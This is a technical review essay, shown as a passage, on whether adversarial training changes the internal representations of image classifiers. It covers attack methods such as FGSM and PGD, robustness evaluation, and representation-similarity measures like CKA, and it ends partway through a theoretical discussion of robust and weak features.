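# Does adversarial training change the latent structure of image classifiers? What comparisons of robust and standard networks show about representation quality

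## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and internal representations

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep giving the right label when someone has made small changes to the image that are meant to cause a mistake. During training, an algorithm alters each image to push the network towards a mistake, and the network learns from the altered image. Researchers have used the method since the mid-2010s, and they usually evaluate it by attacking a set of test images and counting how many the network still labels correctly. Fewer studies examine what happens inside the network. Before it assigns a label, a classifier turns each image into a series of long lists of numbers, and researchers call the space of such lists latent space. Researchers who study this space want to know whether adversarial training rearranges the images in it and, if so, whether the new arrangement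 is better.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a well-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using GoogLeNet, a network that classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. They shifted the pixels by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the network's classification.

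Such a tiny change can do damage because it acts on all the pixels together. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size *m*, and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when ε is small. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Moving each of them by 3% of its range in this way shifts the sum about as much as moving 90 of them across their full range. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its contributions mostly cancel.

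A study of attacks has to limit how much an attacker can change an image. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels, or about 3.1% of the range. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change at once. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 128/255, roughly 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to change a single colour value by 128 levels, or spread it evenly and change every value by about 2.3 levels.

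*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes these budgets as standard for CIFAR-10. A perturbation that uses the full eight levels everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget, so a result under one norm is weak evidence about the other. On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Experimenters set one budget for training and another for the attacks used in testing. The two are often equal, but some of the most informative experiments vary one while holding the other fixed.

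### How the attacks work

Training a network normally involves computing how its loss, a measure of error, changes with its weights. An attacker can use the same machinery to compute how the loss changes with the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

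$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the clean (unattacked) image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *L* the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step gives the most damaging perturbation within the budget. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, and its direction may be quite different eight levels away.

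Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget around the clean image. At each step it moves every value by the step size α, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and implementations also keep values within the valid range from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255 and the common choice of α = 2/255, ten steps allow up to 20 levels of travel. That is enough to cross from one side of the permitted range to the other and to correct some early wrong turns. (The name is slightly confusing, since the attack climbs the loss; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

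The result of PGD can depend on its starting point, so careful evaluations run it several times. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used three random starts per image and 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and kept the worst result for each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many distinct perturbations with very similar losses. They therefore treated PGD as close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients, but conceded that it might miss rare and much worse perturbations.

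### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss on a given image under the network's current weights. The outer problem is to find weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images as in ordinary training. A theorem from optimisation justifies such updates when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition fully holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily.

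Robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But when Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images with larger budgets, the networks overfitted to the one-step attack and were not robust to PGD. Adversarial training therefore usually uses several PGD steps, which takes a lot of computation.

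*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images when the network's outputs differ between a clean image and its attacked version. The penalty's weight controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and stability under attack.

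Here, a standard network is one trained only on unmodified images, and a robust network is one trained on attacked images, by PGD training or a variant such as TRADES. "Robust" describes the training and does not imply that the network resists every attack. Both training objectives evaluate only the network's output, so any reorganisation of the hidden layers is a by-product that only measurement can establish.

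### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the strength of the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and a figure for it means little unless the norm, the attack budget and the attack are also reported. Strictly, an image should count only if no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it. Nobody can test every perturbation, so in practice an image counts if the chosen attack fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

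Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network and attacked it with the same perturbation budget used in training, 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

To make results comparable, many researchers now use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically with FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that flips the label, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The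 settings are fixed in advance, so a researcher cannot weaken the attack by tuning it badly. A few defences have looked strong only because they spoiled the gradients that PGD relies on. Accuracy under AutoAttack can be much lower than under PGD alone. For one fast training method, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, on the same data and at the same budget. For other networks the difference is about one percentage point.

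Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on clean images. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean test images from 94.9% to 87.6% and raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 44.2%. A clean-accuracy loss of about seven points is typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared published robust CIFAR-10 models with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points. Cianfarani and colleagues' robust network was also much more accurate under attack on its training images (98.2%) than on test images (44.2%). A study of representations can therefore get very different results depending on whether it uses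 training or test images.

The best models now do much better than this. The top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is a very large network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The figures for Mądry and colleagues' method are 87.14% and 44.04%, respectively. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the top network on 300 million synthetic images and describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). A modified version of this network, called MeanSparse, scores higher under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, so Bunzel lists it as the most robust. The leaderboard ranks it second because a further attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%.

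Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that people would score about 90% on such attacked images, because roughly a tenth of them no longer fit their original label. So even the leading model is well short of human performance. Researchers often examine the internal representations of networks that are much smaller and less robust than the leading model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18, a common choice, using a fast training method.

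### Layers, representations and the linear readout

A deep classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous one, combines them using its weights, and passes the result on. The numbers that an image produces at a given layer are its representation there, and they can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Ten thousand test images give a cloud of ten thousand points at every layer, and researchers call the shape of that cloud latent structure.

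Most attention goes to the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the output. In the wide residual networks common in this research it often has 640 numbers per image. What happens after it is simple. If *h* is the penultimate representation, the network computes one score for each class *c*,

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant, and it picks the class with the highest score. This final step is the linear readout. It divides the penultimate space into one region per class, with flat boundaries between them.

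An attack changes the image but not the readout, so it can change the label only by moving the penultimate representation *h* across one of those boundaries. The distance that an attack moves *h* is related to the chance that the label changes but does not determine it, because *h* can move a long way alongside a boundary without crossing it, or cross a nearby boundary after a small move.

### Different, steadier or better

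Whether adversarial training changes latent structure is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

One question is whether standard and robust networks arrange images differently in their latent spaces. Researchers give both networks the same clean images and compare the resulting representations with scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the pattern of relations among the images. Comparing coordinates one by one would not work, because two networks that start from different random weights end up with their hidden units in a different order, even when the training is identical.

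Another question is whether representations in robust networks move less under attack. The first step is to measure displacement, the distance between a single network's representations of a clean image and of its attacked version. Displacement should be judged relative to the network's other distances, because a network can shrink all its distances without becoming meaningfully more stable.

Whether a representation is better depends on its purpose. For classification, it should keep the classes well apart. For security, it should change little when an attacker alters the image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) aim more broadly for versatile features that capture an image at a high level. One test of versatility is transfer, which involves freezing the hidden layers, fitting a new readout for a different task, and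 measuring its performance. A representation can also be judged by how closely its distances match human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people in computer vision were using distance between network features to approximate how different two pictures look, and that adversarial examples expose the flaw in this. Two pictures that a person cannot tell apart may be far apart in the network's feature space.

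These aims can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that has learned the strips perfectly makes no errors on clean points but fails on every point under attack, because an attack can always move the point into a strip with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label is right half the time, and no attack changes its answer. If only the stability of its answers mattered, this constant classifier would be ideal, even though it has learned nothing about the data.

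## How the structure and movement of representations are measured

Researchers use some measures to track how far an attack moves representations and others to compare how two networks or layers arrange the same images. Both kinds start from a table of a layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per hidden unit.

### Displacement and its scale

Write $h_i$ for the clean representation of image *i* and $h'_i$ for its representation under attack. The image's displacement is $\|h_i - h'_i\|_2$. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, average it over all *n* images and divide by the median distance between two clean representations in the same network:

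$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|h_i - h'_i\|_2}{\mathrm{median}_{i<j}\,\|h_i - h_j\|_2}$$

Suppose a layer has two units, and three clean images have the representations (0,0), (6,0) and (0,8). The distances between them are 6, 8 and 10, so the median is 8. If an attack moves each representation by 2, the normalised displacement is 2/8, or a quarter of the median distance between clean images.

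Multiplying both features by 10 and dividing the readout's weights by 10 leaves every class score unchanged, because the two factors cancel. The network therefore makes the same predictions on every image, and an attacker would compute the same perturbations. But raw displacement rises from 2 to 20. The median distance also rises, from 8 to 80, so normalised displacement stays at 0.25.

This is why raw distances from different networks are not comparable. Two networks can have the same architecture and behave alike, yet the distances between their representations can differ quite a lot in scale. In the small networks that Ismalej and colleagues trained on MNIST digits, the median distance between clean images was about 31.0 after standard training and 23.1 after training on FGSM images at a budget of 16/255. A raw displacement of 3 would be about 10% of the median distance in the standard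 network and 13% in the FGSM-trained one.

Dividing by the median corrects only for a uniform change of scale. Suppose the readout in the example uses only the first feature, and the attack moves each point by 2 along that feature. Multiplying the second feature by 10 puts the clean points at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,80), and the median distance between them becomes 80. The displacement is still 2, so the normalised figure drops from 0.25 to 0.025, although every prediction, clean or attacked, stays the same. The ratio can also rise without any change in predictions if an attack moves points along a direction that the readout ignores and in which clean images hardly differ.

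In a real network with ten classes and a penultimate layer of 640 numbers, the readout's ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions. The representation can therefore move in at least 630 dimensions without changing any class score. A low normalised displacement could mean that attacks move the representation very little, or that clean images are spread widely along directions that do not affect the label.

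The denominator, the median distance between pairs of images, mostly reflects distances between classes, because about nine in ten pairs in a balanced ten-class test set come from different classes. A network with tightly clustered, widely separated classes will therefore have a low normalised displacement even if attacks move images well outside their original clusters.

### Neighbour recovery and maximum mean discrepancy

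Neighbour recovery avoids the problem of units by using only the order of distances. For each attacked image, one finds the *k* clean representations closest to it and checks whether the image's own clean original is among them:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \in \mathcal{N}_k(h'_i)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(h'_i)$ is the set of those *k* neighbours, and the bracket equals 1 if the original is among them and 0 otherwise. Ismalej and colleagues use *k* = 10 with 1,000 clean images, so an attacked image counts as recovered if its original is among the nearest 1%. The same *k* would be a stricter test with 10,000 images. In the three-point example, recovery with *k* = 1 is 100%, since each attacked point is 2 from its own original and at least 4 from the others.

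Multiplying all the features by a constant leaves neighbour recovery unchanged, but stretching an unused direction can raise it by moving competing neighbours away. Recovery also depends on how crowded the space is. After a tiny move, an altered image in a dense cluster may no longer be matched to its original because dozens of near-identical images are nearby, whereas an isolated image can move much further and still be matched.

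Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole cloud of attacked representations with the whole cloud of clean ones. It uses a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two points into a similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(u,v) = \exp(-\|u-v\|^2/m^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they separate. Ismalej and colleagues set *m* to the median distance among all the points, clean and attacked together, which makes the result independent of the network's overall scale. Then

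$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i,h_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h'_i,h'_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(h_i,h'_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each cloud, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the clouds. If the clouds coincide, the result is zero.

To judge whether an MMD value is large, they run a permutation test. They pool the 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked representations, then randomly shuffle the "clean" and "attacked" labels 1,000 times, recomputing MMD after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. A small p-value means that a random split would rarely produce a difference this large.

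MMD does not use the pairing between clean and attacked points. If an attack moves each of the three points in the example to the position of the next, the two clouds are identical and MMD is exactly zero. But the points have moved by 6, 10 and 8, so normalised displacement is 1.0, and neighbour recovery with *k* = 1 is zero. The pairing also affects the permutation test. When the attack is weak, each clean image is nearly identical to its attacked version, so the real split produces more closely matched groups than almost any random split, and the p-value is close to 1. The test is therefore not very sensitive to small movements, and a high p-value does not show that an attack left every image in place.

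### Measuring in the layer or in an embedding

All of these quantities can be computed from the activations or from an embedding, which is a low-dimensional map of the activations. PHATE makes such a map by linking nearby points in a graph and simulating a random walk along the links to capture the larger structure. It places the points in two or three dimensions so that the distances between them reflect the results of the walk.

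M-PHATE extends PHATE to several snapshots of the same items. Its inventors used it to follow hidden units through training. Their graph has one slice per epoch (one pass through the training data) and links each unit to itself in other epochs. Ismalej and colleagues follow test images instead. For their comparison under attack, they use one clean slice and one attacked slice, and link each image's clean and attacked versions. They calculate their main results from the three-dimensional map and report the figures for the 64-unit layer separately.

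The figures for the layer and the map differ greatly. For the standard network under FGSM at 4/255, neighbour recovery was 1.000 in the layer and 0.783 on the map, and the p-value fell from 0.918 in the layer to 0.123 on the map. At 16/255, neighbour recovery was 0.874 in the layer and 0.247 on the map. Seven in eight images therefore still had their original among the ten nearest in the layer that the readout uses, but someone who saw only the map figures would conclude that the stronger attack had scrambled most neighbourhoods. Reducing 64 dimensions to three probably accounts for much of the difference, because it crowds together points that were well separated.

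The links between the slices also don't show the overall size of the movement. Each has weight $\exp(-(d_i/\sigma)^2)$, where $d_i$ is the displacement of image *i* and σ is the mean displacement of all the images. If every displacement doubles, σ doubles too and the weights stay the same. If an attack shifted every representation by the same amount in the same direction, the distances within each slice would not change either, so the graph would be identical for a short shift and a very long one. The map is useful for looking at patterns, but the figures from the layer itself are better evidence of how far representations move.

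### Comparing two arrangements

To compare two networks, whose hidden units do not correspond, researchers use similarity measures based on relations among images. The most widely used is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for neural networks. Let *X* and *Y* be the activation tables of two layers for the same *n* images, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

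$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is an equivalent and more intuitive way to compute it. Within each network, take the dot product of every pair of images, which gives an *n* × *n* table of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are proportional.

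Rotating or reflecting a representation, renumbering its units or multiplying it all by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction changes it. In the three-point example, multiplying the unused feature by 10 gives a CKA of about 0.90 with the original, though the two networks make identical predictions. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by all linear changes the next layer could undo gives the same score to any two representations with at least as many independent directions as there are images, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also argue that the relative size of directions carries information, since networks trained from different starting weights tend to develop similar large directions.

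Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes the more literal approach of rotating one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measuring what is left over:

$$\min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}$$

*Q* ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) centre both tables and scale them to length 1, then report (2 − distance)/2, so that 1 means a perfect fit. After that scaling the distance cannot exceed √2, so the lowest possible score is about 0.29, and a score of 0.5 indicates a weaker fit than it would on a scale starting at 0. The stretched example scores 0.76.

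CKA and Procrustes both depend mainly on the large-scale layout. Jaccard overlap is a local measure. For each image, one finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each network, divides the number of images on both lists by the number on either, and averages:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^X(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^Y(i)|}{|\mathcal{N}_k^X(i)\cup\mathcal{N}_k^Y(i)|}$$

If two networks agree on five of an image's ten nearest neighbours, the Jaccard score for that image is 5/15, or 0.33. Klabunde and colleagues use *k* = 10 and find neighbours by the angle between centred representations. Two networks could position whole classes differently relative to one another and still get a high Jaccard score if each image kept the same neighbours.

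Researchers also use these measures to compare a single network's clean and attacked representations. The results can differ greatly from displacement. If the attack in the example moves all three points by 2 in the same direction, centring removes the shift and CKA is 1. If it moves each point by 2 towards a boundary halfway between (0,0) and (6,0), CKA is 0.93. Normalised displacement is 0.25 in both cases.

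CKA also responds weakly to small changes of any kind. *AttnDiff* (2026), a study of language models, proves that if the centred table of similarities changes by a fraction ε of its size, CKA falls by at most 2ε². A 10% change can therefore lower CKA by at most 0.02, so an attack can move representations enough to affect the readout even when CKA between clean and attacked images is 0.98.

### What can distort CKA

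A few images can dominate the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of representations, made a copy, and moved some of the points in the copy a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

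Here ρ is the share of points in the smaller group (moved or unmoved), $\bar{x}_S$ is that group's mean, the denominator is the average squared length of all the representations, and *D* is the effective number of dimensions in which they vary. With a single outlier among 10,000 images, the first factor is about 0.0001, so CKA can fall almost to zero while the other 9,999 points stay where they were, although the outlier has to move very far. A whole class doesn't have to move as far. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Davari and colleagues moved one class away from the others without crossing any class boundary, and CKA quickly dropped to about 0. The same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move.

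A small group of images can dominate CKA even when no one has deliberately manipulated the representations. Large networks often have long runs of consecutive layers with very high CKA between them, known as block structure. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced this to a small group of images that produce unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block structure in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. This happens because CKA weights each direction by the variance along it. When one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, CKA only measures whether the two layers agree about that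 direction.

The same weighting makes CKA less sensitive to directions with little variance. Ding and colleagues, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), found that CKA could miss the deletion of such directions even when a classifier needed them. They suggest that Procrustes does better because it depends on squared differences in size between matching directions, while CKA depends on fourth powers, which make moderate differences hard to detect.

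In early layers, CKA may reflect the images more than the networks. Two photographs with similar pixels will usually have similar representations after one or two layers, whatever the weights are. Cui, Kumar and colleagues showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), using the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored lower, at 0.95. After they used regression to remove the part of each similarity table that the raw pixels predicted, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72. The sample was tiny, but the correction also helped in a larger test with 50 pairs of each kind. A high CKA between the early layers of a robust and a standard network is therefore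 weak evidence that they have learned the same features.

The number of images also affects CKA scores. When a layer has far more units than there are images, the plain CKA formula is biased upwards, and even unrelated random features can score close to 1. Nguyen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator that converges to the same value whatever the batch size. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that, for ImageNet models, linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, whereas a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

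Finally, CKA can be changed on purpose with almost no effect on behaviour. Davari and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network to keep its outputs while making the CKA between its layers as low as possible, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They could also raise the similarity between all the layers, or make the chart of layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree. In a network retrained for high similarity, the optimiser had pushed part of one class far away from everything else, much as their formula would suggest.

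CKA still has value despite these criticisms. Nobody trains robust networks to manipulate it, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications. In Kornblith and colleagues' tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, which earlier measures failed to do. The criticisms apply most to conclusions drawn from a single CKA score, and to the inference that two networks work differently because their CKA is low.

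### Using several measures

Researchers usually respond to these problems by reporting several measures that miss different things, as Davari and colleagues recommend. Cianfarani and colleagues relied mainly on CKA to compare robust and standard networks, but they checked their findings against other measures and got similar results. When measures disagree, it is hard to know which to believe, because there is no independent way to determine how similar two representations are.

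*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to deal with this. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, in six tests where there is some reason to expect a particular answer. Two tests use networks that differ only in their random starting point, and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained differently: on labels randomised to different degrees, on images with artificial clues to the label, or with different amounts of image augmentation (random alterations such as crops). The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

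No measure ranked first in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. Jaccard overlap, which few researchers use, ranked first for vision, and Procrustes was in the top half in all three domains. Preprocessing also affected the rankings, as two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they scale the tables to length 1 ranked sixth and 11th for vision.

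The overall ranking hides a good deal of variation. These are the results for ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where 1 is the best possible score in every row:

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy (correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Differences in predicted probabilities (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Randomised labels (separation of groups) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
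| Artificial clues (separation of groups) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation (separation of groups) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers (correlation) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

On this network, CKA does at least as well as Jaccard in five of the six tests, despite its lower overall rank for vision. ReSi does not include adversarially trained networks. Its augmentation test is probably the closest substitute, since it also involves networks trained on altered images, and all three measures separate those groups fairly well. But the highest correlation between any of the 24 measures and differences in predicted probabilities on this network was only 0.45. Similarity scores are thus better at detecting that two networks were trained differently than at estimating how differently they will behave.

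## What theory predicts about hidden features and their displacement

Displacement and similarity scores describe a layer's geometry but not the readout that turns the layer's representation into a label. A short calculation that includes the readout gives the distance a representation can move before the label can change, and a limit on how far an attack can move it.

### When displacement can change a label

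Suppose a network assigns an image to class *a*. Its margin over a rival class *b* is the lead of one score over the other:

$$m = s_a - s_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b)$$

An attack replaces *h* with *h* + Δ. The constants stay the same, so the margin becomes *m* + $(w_a - w_b)\cdot\Delta$. A dot product cannot be more negative than minus the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the margin falls by at most $\|w_a - w_b\|\,\|\Delta\|$. The label therefore cannot flip from *a* to *b* while

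$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{m}{\|w_a - w_b\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the straight-line distance from *h* to the boundary between the two classes. A ten-class network has nine such distances for each image, and the smallest is the safe radius. The nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class, because a lower-scoring class may have a weight vector that differs more from $w_a$.

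The layers below the readout limit how far *h* can move. Let *L* be their local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of movement in *h* to change in the image, for images within the budget. Then *h* moves at most *L*ε, and the label cannot change if *L*ε is less than the safe radius. *L* and ε must use the same norm for changes to the image. If *L* is defined with straight-line distance in pixel space, ε must be the ℓ2 length of the largest permitted perturbation.

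In principle, this proves that an image is safe from every attack within the budget. But nobody can compute *L* exactly for a large network, and the simplest upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too loose. Measuring displacement under PGD doesn't give an upper bound either, because PGD is designed to increase the loss, and another perturbation might move the representation further.

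The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a representation can move many times its safe radius and keep its label if it moves along directions that do not affect the readout.

The comparison with the safe radius does at least solve the problem of scale, because rescaling the features, and the readout to match, changes both distances by the same factor. Normalised displacement is also free of scale, but the median distance it divides by has no fixed relation to the boundary. Take two networks in which $\|w_a - w_b\|$ is 2 and only class *b* threatens the label:

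| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance between clean images | 10 | 10 |
| Margin before the attack | 1 | 6 |
| Safe radius | 0.5 | 3 |
| Displacement, straight towards the boundary | 0.6 | 2 |
| Normalised displacement | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Margin after the attack | −0.2 | 2 |

The attack moves the representation less than a third as far in network A as in network B, yet only A misclassifies the image. A's score gap starts at 1 and falls by 1.2, so it becomes negative. B's gap falls by 4, but its label stays the same. Ranking the two networks' robustness by displacement, raw or normalised, would put them in the wrong order.

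A network that maps every image to the same point is the limiting case. Its displacement and Lipschitz constant are both zero, and its normalised displacement is undefined (zero divided by zero). Like the constant classifier in Zhang and colleagues' toy example, it is perfectly stable and useless. Real networks can also become too insensitive, though much less drastically.

So training can protect a label either by moving clean images further from the boundary or by making the layers below respond less to small changes. Ordinary training rewards a larger lead on clean images but has no term for *L*. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to get robustness from the arrangement of classes alone. They trained one layer at a time and added a penalty that keeps the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a target slightly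 above 1. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM and random noise than in an ordinarily trained network. But the penalty depends only on distances between clean images, so it doesn't directly limit *L*, and FGSM, a one-step attack, is a weak test of whether *L* has fallen.

### Reliable features and weak ones

The bound does not explain why adversarial training would change hidden features rather than only move the decision boundaries. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers one explanation based on the data, using a small problem in which accuracy and robustness require different features. Each example has the label +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other *d* features are only weakly correlated with the label. Each is drawn from a normal distribution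 with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

With *d* = 10,000 and η = 3/√*d* = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and has the right sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on this average and largely ignore the feature that is right 95% of the time.

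An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature at once. This moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, the other class's usual value, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average drops below 1%. The reliable feature falls only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only this feature stays at 95%. If the average and the reliable feature were two hidden units, the attack would move the first by the full distance between its class centres and the second by 3% of the distance between its own.

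Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier, however complex, faces the trade-off in this problem. One with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because an attacked example whose reliable feature is correct looks just like a clean example of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. Such clean examples make up 5% of the data, and a classifier with 1% error must get at least four in five of them right. It then gets at least four in five of the attacked lookalikes wrong. The lookalikes come from the other 95% of the data, so it classifies at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%, correctly under attack. For a linear classifier (and a slightly larger η), they also proved that ordinary training gives less than 1% accuracy under attack, while training on attacked data produces a classifier that uses the reliable feature and gets 95% accuracy with or without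 an attack.

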